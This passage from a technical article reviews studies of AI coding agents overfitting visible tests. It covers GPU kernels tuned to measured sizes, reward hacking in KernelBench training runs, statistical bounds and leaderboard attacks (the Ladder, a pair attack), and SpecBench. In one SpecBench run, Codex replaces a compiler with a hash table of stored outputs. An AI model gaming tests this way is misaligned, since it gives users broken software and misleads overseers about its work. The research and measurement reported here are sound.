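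The LogUp failure looks more like an ordinary bug. The task lets the user choose between two prime numbers for the arithmetic, and every visible configuration used the larger one. Gemini wrote code for both, but one constant in the code for the smaller prime was off by 5 in about 9 billion. The search never ran that code, so no feedback could have exposed the error. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its kernel was 46.0 times as fast on the visible configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one.

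**Fitted statistics.** The bucket-sorting kernel described earlier was fast because the visible data filled the buckets evenly. Opus 4.7 solved the task differently, with a list sized for about two matches per chunk of data and a slow fallback for when the list overflows, which happens on uneven data. Though the two designs differ in most other ways, both assume even data, and both lost almost all of their gain when it was uneven. Opus's kernel fell from 8.36 to 1.18, just enough to count as a transfer.

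Gemini's winning kernel for the Goldilocks transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses whole numbers, gained its speed on small inputs, but at the held-out size the starting kernel was already limited by memory bandwidth. On the held-out grid for Opus's wave simulation, the starting kernel and the new one both ran at 97% of the maximum. Neither case is an example of Goodhart's law, since the improvements were real but had no effect at the held-out sizes.

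Excluding these two cases, 14 of the 53 wins failed because of something in the kernel. Another four passed on a leaked test, which brings the total to 18, or 34%.

Writing special code for particular sizes isn't itself a fault. Opus 4.7 wrote and tuned separate code for each of a hash function's three widths, and its kernel transferred, though with a small gain of 1.06. On the Monte Carlo task, GPT-5.5 wrote versions for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions and a general one for the rest, and its kernel was 18.6 times as fast on the held-out case. Fingerprinting does harm when the model tunes the measured sizes and neglects the others, and feedback from visible tests alone gives it no reason to tune the others. GPT-5.5 explained a fast path for grids 256 cells wide by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

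### A fast path for degree 2

The sumcheck kernel shows how such a fast path works. It ran 8.14 times as fast on the visible configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. One round of sumcheck of degree d starts from d tables of numbers. The kernel takes a matching pair of entries from each table and draws a straight line through each pair. It evaluates each line at 0, 1 and so on up to d, multiplies the values from all d tables at each point, and adds up the products over all pairs.

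Suppose d is 2 and the pairs are (3, 5) in the first table and (2, 6) in the second. The lines continue to 7 and 10, so the three products are

3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 6 = 30 and 7 × 10 = 70.

The real kernel does the same modulo a large prime. At degree 2 it needs three multiplications per pair. At degree 3 it needs eight, because there are three tables and four points, with two multiplications at each point.

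The task required kernels to read the degree at runtime instead of hard-coding it. Opus 4.7's kernel reads the degree and checks whether it equals 2. If so, it runs three multiplications written out one after another, and otherwise it runs a general loop. Every visible configuration had degree 2, so the search never timed the loop.

The degree may not explain the whole difference, because the held-out configuration also used a different prime. Gallego repeated this search once with Opus 4.7. The new winner had no test for degree 2 but showed nearly the same gap, with 5.3 on the visible configurations and 0.89 on the held-out one. Opus had rewritten multiplication only for the visible prime. When Gallego varied the degree and the prime separately, the new kernel was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the starting kernel with the visible prime, and 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with the other.

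A speedup could carry over to a configuration the kernel was not tuned on. GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel was 10.1 times as fast on the visible configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one.

### A slowdown with no branch in the code

Carry-less multiplication is binary long multiplication in which the rows are combined by exclusive-or instead of addition, so nothing carries. For example, 11 times 11 in binary (3 times 3) becomes 11 exclusive-or 110, which is 101, or 5 instead of 9. Some encryption methods rely on it. Apple's GPUs have no instruction for it, so a kernel has to build it from simpler operations.

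The task's central subroutine multiplies two 64-bit numbers in this way. Going through the second number bit by bit takes 64 steps. Opus 4.7 rewrote the subroutine to build a table of the first number times each of the 16 possible four-bit values, then go through the second number four bits at a time, which takes 16 steps. Each thread keeps its own copy of the table.

The visible configurations multiply 128-bit numbers, and each product uses the subroutine three times. On these, the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The held-out configuration multiplies 256-bit numbers, which takes five 128-bit products and therefore 15 uses. The compiler copies the subroutine into the kernel at every use, and with 15 copies each thread ran out of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Threads then had to keep moving data to slower memory and back. The answers were still right, but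 the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting kernel's speed.

Nothing in this code checks which configuration is running, and in ten rounds of reasoning Opus 4.7 never mentioned the 256-bit case. Gallego classifies the kernel as a fingerprint because its speed depends on the configuration. That is debatable, since the kernel doesn't detect the configuration. A language model that graded the kernel without seeing Gallego's verdict classified it as fitted statistics instead. A reviewer looking for suspicious branches would have found none, but running the 256-bit case was enough to expose the problem.

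The kernels from Gemini and GPT-5.5 did not run out of storage, possibly because their methods need less of it. Gemini's speedup rose from 3.44x on the visible configurations to 4.13x on the held-out one, and GPT-5.5's rose from 4.25x to 4.49x.

### Held-out settings named in the prompt

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. The Kyber description listed the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, as 3329 or 8380417, and all the visible configurations used 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate version for each modulus, and its kernel passed with a held-out speedup of 4.08. The search never received results from the held-out configuration, but the kernel contained code written for it.

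To test the effect of this mistake, Gallego had each model work on the three tasks twice more, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed. When the prompt included the setting, four of the nine final kernels had code dedicated to it. The same four combinations of task and model produced no such code when the setting was removed.

One other kernel was for a task that applies a hash function many times in a row. GPT-5.5 wrote code for 32-byte outputs, the held-out size, although the prompt did not include that size. The model could guess it because 32 bytes is a standard size in published cryptography. GPT-5.5 had also tuned the kernel for the other sizes, and it was 20.8 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

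The effect on the held-out results is much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed with the setting in the prompt and eight of nine without it. Gallego stresses GPT-5.5's result on Kyber, where the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the setting. But the other two models did better without it on the same task. Gemini's speedup rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. With only one search for each combination, chance could account for changes of this size. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for a hidden test when the prompt describes it, but weak evidence about how much that inflates a held-out score.

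### How much weight the 30% can bear

If the 53 wins were independent trials, the 95% interval around 30% would be about 20% to 44%. They aren't fully independent, because each task can contribute up to three. All the timings come from one chip, and each model ran one search per task.

Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches to see how much the results depended on chance. The sumcheck gap reappeared, and a hash kernel again transferred. The carry-less multiplication win did not recur, because none of the ten new kernels beat the starting kernel. So a fingerprint, or even a win, can depend on which kernels the model happens to write.

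The causes are less certain than the timings. For the 16 failures and five related kernels, the second grading matched the first in 15 of 21 cases. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a held-out speedup of 0.94 or 0.97 reflects a flaw in the kernel or only noise.

The figure also depends on which configurations Gallego held out. He chose several to differ sharply from the visible ones, with another prime, another kind of number or very uneven data. A user whose inputs resemble the visible ones would see fewer failures. However, held-out configurations closer to the visible ones would have missed some failures. Two of GPT-5.5's fingerprints showed up only because the model had written fast paths for powers of two and the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 cells wide, which are not powers of two.

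### Eight unseen shapes for every task

In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested kernels on eight unseen configurations per task and focused more on whether the answers stayed correct. Their benchmark, from the chip maker AMD, has 196 tasks. In 24, a coding agent has to speed up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In 148, it has to speed up an existing Triton kernel, usually from vLLM, a program for running language models. In the other 24, it gets only PyTorch code and has to write a HIP kernel from scratch.

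The agents were Cursor Agent, Claude Code and Codex, in eight combinations with different models. They could compile, test and time their kernels for up to an hour, and the prompt asked for up to three versions. Each task had several visible input shapes.

Another agent wrote the unseen configurations after reading each task's code and tests. It aimed for variety, including prime sizes such as 37 and 4,003, a single-row matrix of 65,536 numbers, sizes two to four times larger or smaller than the visible ones, and shapes from real language models. The original code could not handle some of these, so Younesian and colleagues report how often the agent's kernel was correct on tasks where the original code was also correct.

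| Task type | Still correct on unseen configurations |
|---|---|
| Existing HIP kernel | 93.6% to 100% |
| Existing Triton kernel | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| HIP kernel written from scratch | 59.7% to 90.3% |

The ranges cover the eight combinations of agent and model.

An agent that writes a kernel from scratch has to decide how much memory to reserve, how many threads to start and where the loops end. It can easily take those numbers from the visible shapes. In one task, a kernel for part of a neural network reserved room for 32 rows, which was enough for every visible shape, and ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch. It stopped with an error on an unseen shape with 64 rows.

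An agent that improves an existing kernel usually starts from code that already handles many sizes, but it doesn't always keep the code that general. One HIP kernel for a loss function, which reached a speedup of 28.9, had room for only 32 channels and failed at 37. Triton also encourages general code because its programs work on blocks of data and mask any part of a block that lies beyond the edge of the data. But one Triton kernel used a counting function that accepts only powers of two, and an unseen configuration had a number that was not a power of two.

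When a kernel raises an error, the user at least knows that something is wrong, whereas Opus 4.7's Monte Carlo kernel returned wrong samples without one. Silent failures occurred here too. One Triton kernel passed on all the visible shapes but returned numbers that were off by as much as 4.70 on an unseen one.

The difference between the task types is probably smaller than the table suggests. The lowest figure, 59.7%, seems to belong to Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4. Only 69.4% of its from-scratch kernels were correct even on visible shapes, because the rest did not compile. With 24 tasks and three runs, 69.4% is 50 of 72 kernels and 59.7% is 43 of 72. If the kernels that did not compile count as failures on unseen shapes, as these numbers imply, then about seven kernels failed only on the unseen shapes. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex also had seven such failures, since its kernels passed every visible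 test and 90.3% of the unseen ones, or 65 of 72.

Which tasks are counted may widen the difference further. PyTorch handles almost any shape, so nearly all the difficult tests stay in the comparison for kernels written from scratch. When an original HIP or Triton kernel fails a difficult test, the task is dropped, so the agent's kernel is not judged on that test.

Speedups carried over well to unseen shapes. For existing Triton kernels, the average speedup on unseen shapes was within 10% of the average on visible shapes for every combination, and for existing HIP kernels some averages rose by more than 20%. These averages include only tasks on which the kernel was correct, and they can hide a few large slowdowns. Still, the result is much better than Gallego's. One likely reason is weaker optimization pressure, since the agents wrote about three versions with several shapes in view, and no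 search kept only the top-scoring version. Another is that the unseen configurations mostly changed the shape of the input, while many of Gallego's changed the calculation itself.

### Kernels inside a training run

As the lazily optimised kernels showed, a fast kernel may barely speed up the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper from Weco AI, tested for this by putting kernels into whole training runs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reprints the paper as an appendix.

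The kernel experiment used 43 tasks from KernelBench, including activation functions, normalisation layers and attention. At each of 100 steps, an agent proposed changes, timed the kernel in isolation and used the result to decide what to try next. Zhao and colleagues then inserted the kernel into the training code of a common type of model and measured how many examples training processed per second. They labelled a kernel as reward hacking if it was faster than the reference in isolation but training with it either was no faster or failed to run.

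That happened in 73.8% of the optimisations. The figure combines three models and five versions of the agent, four of which prompted the model to criticise its own search. For the version without that prompt, the rate was 78.5%, ranging from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The second experiment used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contest problems, such as scheduling and packing, with no known perfect solution. The agent saw its score on a limited set of cases, but the real score came from the full hidden set. In 46.8% of these optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The lower rate makes sense because the hidden cases pose the same problem as the visible ones, whereas training a neural network tests a kernel in ways that timing it in isolation does not.

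For example, training has to calculate gradients, which show how to adjust each weight. An isolated timing may run only the forward calculation, and the paper lists disabling gradients among the edits that can raise a score this way. Other kernels may suit only the measured shapes, or lower the numerical precision for the whole program. These are all good reasons to distrust the visible score. But the label also covers correct kernels that really are faster, if the operation takes up so little of the training time that the gain can't be distinguished from noise. Money spent on such a kernel is wasted, but the kernel isn't an exploit.

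The paper's abstract also reports that reward hacking rose from 26.4% at 10 search steps to 57.8% at 100. The results section describes these figures as the gap between success on the visible measure and success on the real one. For instance, if 90% of tasks improved on the visible measure and 32.2% on the real one, the gap would be 57.8 points. This gap can widen even if real performance never falls, because a longer search finds visible gains on more tasks. The rise therefore shows that longer searches helped the visible score much more than the real one, but it doesn't show that they made kernels worse.

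The rate of reward hacking depends on the agent's own code as well as on the model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite another's search strategy and memory over eight days, while the model inside the second agent stayed the same. They accepted a rewrite when it did better on hidden data from other kinds of tasks. They then ran the kernel test on 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, and found reward hacking in 21 pairs (55%) with the original agent and 12 (32%) with the final one. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The experiment didn't show which rewrites were responsible, and a difference of nine pairs is fairly small, but the result suggests that better search can find more of the gains that carry over.

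### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The three studies' figures (30% for fingerprinting, up to 40% for hard-coded sizes, and 74% for reward hacking) are not directly comparable, because each has a different denominator and comes from a different test.

| Study | Share of | Counts as a failure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Kernels at least 1.05 times as fast on visible configurations | Wrong, or less than 1.05 times as fast, on one held-out configuration | 30% |
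| Younesian and colleagues | From-scratch tasks whose original code was correct on unseen configurations | Wrong answer or error, at any speed | 9.7% to 40.3% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | All KernelBench optimisations | Faster in isolation, but training no faster or broken | 73.8% |

Suppose a kernel is correct everywhere, 3 times as fast as the reference on the visible sizes and 1.3 times as fast on a new size. It transfers by Gallego's rule and passes by that of Younesian and colleagues. If its operation takes 1% of a training run's time, the kernel speeds up the whole run at the new size by only about 0.23%. If the run's timing varies by 1%, the run will measure as no faster than before about 40% of the time, and the workshop paper's rule will then label the kernel as reward hacking.

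Under the workshop's rule, a kernel that is 4% faster in isolation but has no effect on training is also reward hacking. Gallego wouldn't count that kernel as a win, so it couldn't add to the 30%. A kernel that is slower than the original on every unseen shape passes Younesian and colleagues' test as long as its answers are right.

Results can still be compared within each study, where the rule stays the same. Kernels written from scratch broke more often than rewritten ones, and the final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' study did better than the one it started from.

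### From search to reinforcement learning

None of these experiments trained a model, so their rates don't predict how many fingerprints reinforcement learning would produce. But the incentive is the same, because a search keeps the kernel with the highest visible score, GRPO makes high-scoring kernels more likely, and neither uses information about configurations the harness doesn't run. In the earlier example of eight sampled kernels, the update pushed hardest towards the specialised kernel and away from six of the seven general ones, although all seven were faster than the specialised kernel on other sizes.

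Training can only reinforce kernels that a model already writes at least occasionally. Gallego found that three leading models meet this condition for fingerprinting kernels, writing them within 10 to 15 attempts without being told to game the test and without any change to their weights.

Training can carry a shortcut over to other tasks, but some shortcuts are useless there. A branch for degree 2, for example, does nothing for a Fourier transform. Training on many tasks would therefore be more likely to strengthen a general habit of writing fast code for the sizes in the prompt and neglecting other sizes. KernelBench has one fixed size per task, so that habit would never reduce the reward there. It is still unknown whether models acquire the habit this way, because the training systems described earlier mostly timed their kernels at the sizes used in training.

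Training also applies more optimisation pressure than Gallego's searches did, because a training run scores far more kernels. The gap in the Weco study grew over 100 steps, which suggests that more optimisation makes the problem worse. But those were steps of a search on one task, while an update to a model's weights has to work across many tasks, and this could weaken any shortcut that helps with only a few.

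AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?* (2026) says that the benchmark's compilation, correctness and speed results can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, although the software includes no training code. According to AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes*, the benchmark can also test kernels on unseen shapes. A developer could therefore run a direct test by training a model on the visible shapes alone and checking after every few updates whether its kernels still work on the unseen ones.

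## How often the same tests can be reused before the score misleads

If that developer uses the checks to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep, the unseen shapes are no longer held-out tests. The developer learns something about those shapes from each result, so the version they keep is chosen partly because it happens to suit them. Statisticians call it adaptive data analysis when what someone tries next depends on earlier results from the same data. Visible tests have this problem from the start of a search, because the model receives each round's results before it writes the next kernel. Once test results have influenced a program, the program is no longer independent of the tests, and the usual formulas for sampling error don't apply.

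### A classifier built from noise

The formal study of this problem began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated it on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 data points for training and another 10,000 as a holdout, a set kept aside for checking. Each point had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout.

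The analyst had used the holdout for only two things, checking the variables and then testing the classifier. But each variable that passed the check had a slight advantage on the holdout by chance, and together the 500 variables inflated the classifier's holdout score by 13 points.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, which lets the analyst use the training data freely but query the holdout only through an algorithm. If a score is about the same on both sets, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. With this algorithm, the same analyst no longer overfitted the holdout. Hardt (2015) says in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the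 holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many.

### The Ladder

In machine learning competitions, teams submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission matches the same hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. A competitor submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k random submissions and n labels, the score rises by an amount of order √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions against 4,000 labels would bring the vote's score to about 57%, while its accuracy on any other data would still be 50%.

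The Ladder is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so a competitor can't tell which failed submissions came close. Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the published best score is at most roughly the cube root of log(k)/n, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error.

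The Ladder works because it limits how many different histories of feedback are possible. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) count these histories for a version that reveals only whether each submission set a new record, which the first always does. If the seventh record comes at or before submission 50, about 14 million histories are possible up to that record. Without a limit on records, 50 submissions would allow about 560 trillion.

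Gallego's search gave much more feedback than the Ladder does, because the model received the speed and correctness of every attempt, including rejected ones.

### An upper bound on the inflation

Gallego applies the same kind of counting to searches for programs. Suppose the harness scores every program by its average over the same N configurations, on a scale whose highest and lowest values differ by B. Let k be the number of bits of feedback, where one bit is one yes-or-no answer. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a measured score that exceeds its true score by more than

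r = B√(((k+1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

The true score here is the expected score on fresh draws, so the bound doesn't cover a shifted distribution.

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the model's random choices in advance. The first program is then settled, and each later one depends only on the answers so far. With yes-or-no answers there is one possible first program, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. Ten rounds give a tree of 1,023 programs, or 1,024 with the starting kernel. The general formula allows for up to 2^(k+1).
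2. This tree exists before anyone draws the test configurations, so each program in it is independent of them. Hoeffding's inequality then applies: the chance that a program's average over N independent tests exceeds its true score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which is the union bound. The chance that any program in the tree looks better than it is by more than r is therefore at most 2^(k+1) × exp(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

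A search follows only one path through the tree, but the guarantee covers all of them, so it holds even if the model games the tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses a similar argument for agents that improve themselves. Its method shows an agent only whether each change was accepted, and divides the allowed error probability among all possible histories of decisions.

### From 3 configurations to 67,000

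One of Gallego's searches has three configurations and ten rounds. At one bit per round and β = 0.05, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 3.0, or about 10.6. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives r = 1.33B. A measured score of 0.9 would then guarantee only a true score above −0.43, which is uninformative because scores in these searches lie between 0 and 1.

Reuse accounts for only part of this, because three tests are too few even without it. For one kernel that nobody had changed in response to feedback, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound of 0.71B on three configurations.

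The next table shows how many configurations the formula requires to bring r down to 0.1B at β = 0.05. Gallego works out the rows for 10 and 1,920 bits, and the same calculation gives the others. The top row uses Hoeffding's inequality alone.

| Feedback | Bits | Configurations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, one program fixed in advance | 0 | 150 |
| One bit per round, 10 rounds | 10 | 530 |
| Three speeds per round, each rounded to one of 128 levels, 10 rounds | 210 | 7,500 |
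| One bit per round, 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 35,000 |
| Three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, 10 rounds | 1,920 | 67,000 |

The formula counts every bit the harness could send, although the last digits of a timing are mostly noise. Rounding the speeds therefore cuts the requirement to about a ninth and probably removes little information that a search could use.

The bottom row assumes that the harness reports only three numbers per round, however many configurations it runs. If it reported a separate speed for each configuration, as Gallego's does for its three, k would grow in proportion to N. Then r would stay near 15B, and adding configurations would never produce a useful guarantee.

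### Gaining score from comparisons alone

Gallego also proves a lower bound on the inflation, so no formula that holds for every possible search could give a much smaller limit. The proof assumes that the tests fall into m equally common types, that a program can detect which type it is running on, and that its score on each type can be raised or lowered by σ. Kernels can often detect the type because they read sizes and parameters when they run, as the sumcheck kernel did with the degree.

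The attacker pairs the types. For each pair, the attacker submits a program that gains σ on one type and loses σ on the other, and checks whether it beats the unmodified program. The result shows which of the two types is more common in the test set. The final program gains on the more common type in each pair and loses on the other. Both types are equally common among fresh draws, so the final program's true score is the same as the unmodified program's.

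Suppose 48 tests cover 12 types, grouped into six pairs with test counts of 5 and 3, 6 and 2, 4 and 4, 7 and 3, 4 and 3, and 5 and 2. The unmodified program scores 50 out of 100 on every test. The final program scores 100 on the first type in each pair and 0 on the second. It scores 100 on 31 of the 48 tests, so its measured score is 64.6, but its true score is still 50. Six yes-or-no answers were enough to raise the measured score by almost 15 points. In Gallego's simulation of an attack this size, the average gain was 14 points, well above the 3 that the theorem guarantees.

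In general, m/2 comparisons raise the measured score by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average, provided there are at least four tests per type. Each comparison gives one bit of feedback, so the gain from k bits is of order √(k/N), the same order as the upper bound. Four times as much feedback can therefore about double the inflation.

The attack proves what is possible but poorly predicts what a search would do, because the theorem's assumptions also allow a program that gains σ on every type. That program has a higher measured score than the attack's final program, and its true performance is also better, so a search for high scores would favour it. Specialising has an advantage when improving every type takes more work than improving only the measured ones, which is often the case for kernels.

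With only three configurations, the theorem's condition of four tests per type is not met. The score can still be inflated, because a kernel can then recognise each measured configuration exactly, and only the range B limits the inflation.

### Axes with too many values to list

The attack works only if the program can recognise the tests. If a property that varies between configurations has only a few plausible values, the program can include a branch for each one. Kyber and related schemes, for example, use only a few standard moduli. Input sizes can come from a range of 100,000 values or more, which is too many for the program to have a branch for each.

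Gallego proves that if a program treats at most L named values differently from the rest, the expected inflation is at most

2σL√(μ/N),

where μ is the probability of the most likely value. Take 2,048 tests whose sizes come from 100,000 equally likely values, and a program with branches for 128 of them. On average, fewer than three of the tests have a size that the program names. The formula limits the inflation to about 0.018σ. If the axis had only 128 equally likely values, the pair attack would gain at least 0.031σ, and about 0.14σ in simulation.

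This protection works only if the tests are drawn at random from the whole axis. If a harness always measures the same three sizes, the other 99,997 add no protection, because a program needs only three branches to score well. A held-out size drawn at random can still expose such a program, which is unlikely to have a branch for it.

The theorem also covers only programs that branch on individual values. The pair attack works again if a program divides the sizes into 128 equally likely ranges and treats each range as a type. In a simulation with 25,600 possible values, Gallego found that branching on ranges produced about 47 times as much inflation as branching on single values. A long list of possible sizes also doesn't help against kernels like those for bucket sorting, which relied on evenly spread data and had no branch for any particular configuration.

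### Why a useless bound doesn't prove inflation

When r is larger than the whole range of scores, the theorem can't rule out any amount of inflation, and it doesn't estimate the actual amount. The bound was uninformative for all 53 wins in Gallego's searches, but 37 of them still carried over to the held-out configuration.

The theorem doesn't strictly describe those searches either. It assumes the configurations are independent random draws, but Gallego chose them by hand. It concerns an ordinary average, while the searches used a geometric mean. It also requires feedback from a finite set of possible answers, and randomised or continuous feedback needs a different proof. These doubts concern only how well the theorem fits the benchmark, since the proof checker Lean verified the argument, taking two standard inequalities as given.

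Ordinary reuse of a test set has often distorted scores only a little. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 public labels. The leading submissions did slightly worse on those labels than on the 8,400 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

Bertran and colleagues tested AI agents on eight machine learning tasks, such as classifying images and training a small language model. Each agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score after each round. On all eight tasks, that score stayed close to the score on a separate holdout. Agents that were told only whether each model had set a new record did at least as well. In these runs, the gap between the two scores on the five classification tasks was at most 1.9 percentage points, within guaranteed margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points.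 The guarantees were useful because each validation set had at least 5,000 examples.

The gaps were probably small because the agents used much less information than they received. Bertran and colleagues had a language model condense each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). They then gave this description to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The new agent matched the original's performance to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. The upper bound depends on everything the feedback could have revealed, but a strategy that fits in 32 tokens can contain little of it.

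The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents working from 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, so failure to reproduce a result is a useful warning sign of overfitting.

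Both findings are less reassuring for kernels. A harness with three configurations has far fewer tests than these validation sets, and the configurations are usually available to the model. A short description also wouldn't rule out fingerprinting, since "add a fast path for grids 256 cells wide" takes only a few tokens.

Reuse may also be riskier when a benchmark reports scores on several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards whose users can weight the criteria as they like, so that many different programs can count as the best. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of tests needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is about as large as that logarithm, the number of tests needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions instead. For a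 million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission randomly assigned every question to one of two existing models. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed separate task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. A kernel developer who picks the best-scoring kernel for each input size is also using separate scores. The attack used thousands of deliberately random submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

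## Visible and hidden tests in ordinary software

Most software that models write is longer than a GPU kernel, is not scored on speed, and has many features that have to work together. Its test scores can also mislead, but the failures tend to appear when features interact rather than at new input sizes.

### Testing features one at a time and together

Zhao and colleagues measured this with SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. The tasks range in size from a JSON parser, whose reference implementation has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel (the system's core program, unrelated to GPU kernels), with about 110,000 lines. For each task, a coding agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests to run while it works. Each visible test exercises one feature. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine those features.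 A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average.

The held-out gap here is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. The held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, and each reference implementation passes both suites, so a complete program would have a gap of zero. A program that passes no tests would also have a gap of zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the visible score. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap", though bugs can also produce a gap in a program that wasn't written to game the tests.

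They ran the agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times, with several models and three search strategies. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The held-out results varied much more, partly with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

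Length is only a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have intricate rules, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways that features can interact, which grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 40 form 780. But the visible suites also cover the large programs more thinly. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of sparse testing. Adding tests that combine features to the visible suites narrowed the gap on some tasks and widened it on others.

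Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest still had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Visible scores were almost the same across models, while held-out scores rose clearly with ability. A developer who saw only the visible scores would have concluded that a cheaper, weaker model was just as good.

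No search strategy reliably closed the gap between visible and held-out scores. The simplest strategy, Linear, keeps revising a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch does the same but returns the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the highest-scoring program so far. Codex got its best held-out scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was similar under all three, at 43 to 48 points. Longer searches didn't consistently narrow the gap either. Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small gaps that grew in later steps, and the worst gaps persisted throughout.

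### A compiler that looks up its answers

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a program that looks up stored outputs instead of compiling. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. When the program receives source code, it hashes the text, looks up the hash in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

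Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A user would have been better off with the real compiler, which handles some programs that Codex had never seen.

The table is the simplest form of fingerprinting. Almost any new test would expose it, even a program that used only one feature, because the new code wouldn't be in the table.

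A database written for another SpecBench task had a fault that was harder to find. In the query language SQL, JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. The agent had written separate code for each, and each piece passed its own tests, so the database scored 100% on the visible suite. But the pieces didn't share information about columns. A query for departments with more than ten employees, for instance, might join employees to their departments, group the rows by department name and then filter the groups. The GROUP BY code couldn't find the department name, because that column came from the join.

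The database passed only 35% of the held-out tests. With only 11 of these tests, each counts for about 9 points, so the 65-point gap is imprecise, but it is far too large for one or two chance failures to explain. More tests of single features would probably have missed the fault.

Zhao and colleagues found no deliberate exploit in the database. The agent had worked through the features one by one, as the visible tests encouraged. When the researchers sorted a sample of programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, but disconnected features and mishandled edge cases were much more common. Weaker models wrote fewer sound programs and more programs with disconnected features.

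A project with human supervision and a much larger test suite also had a gap between its visible and held-out scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, while people guided the work and checked it against the GCC torture suite, which has more than 900 programs for testing compilers. The compiler passes all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for the autonomous AIDE agents on the same task was 55 points.

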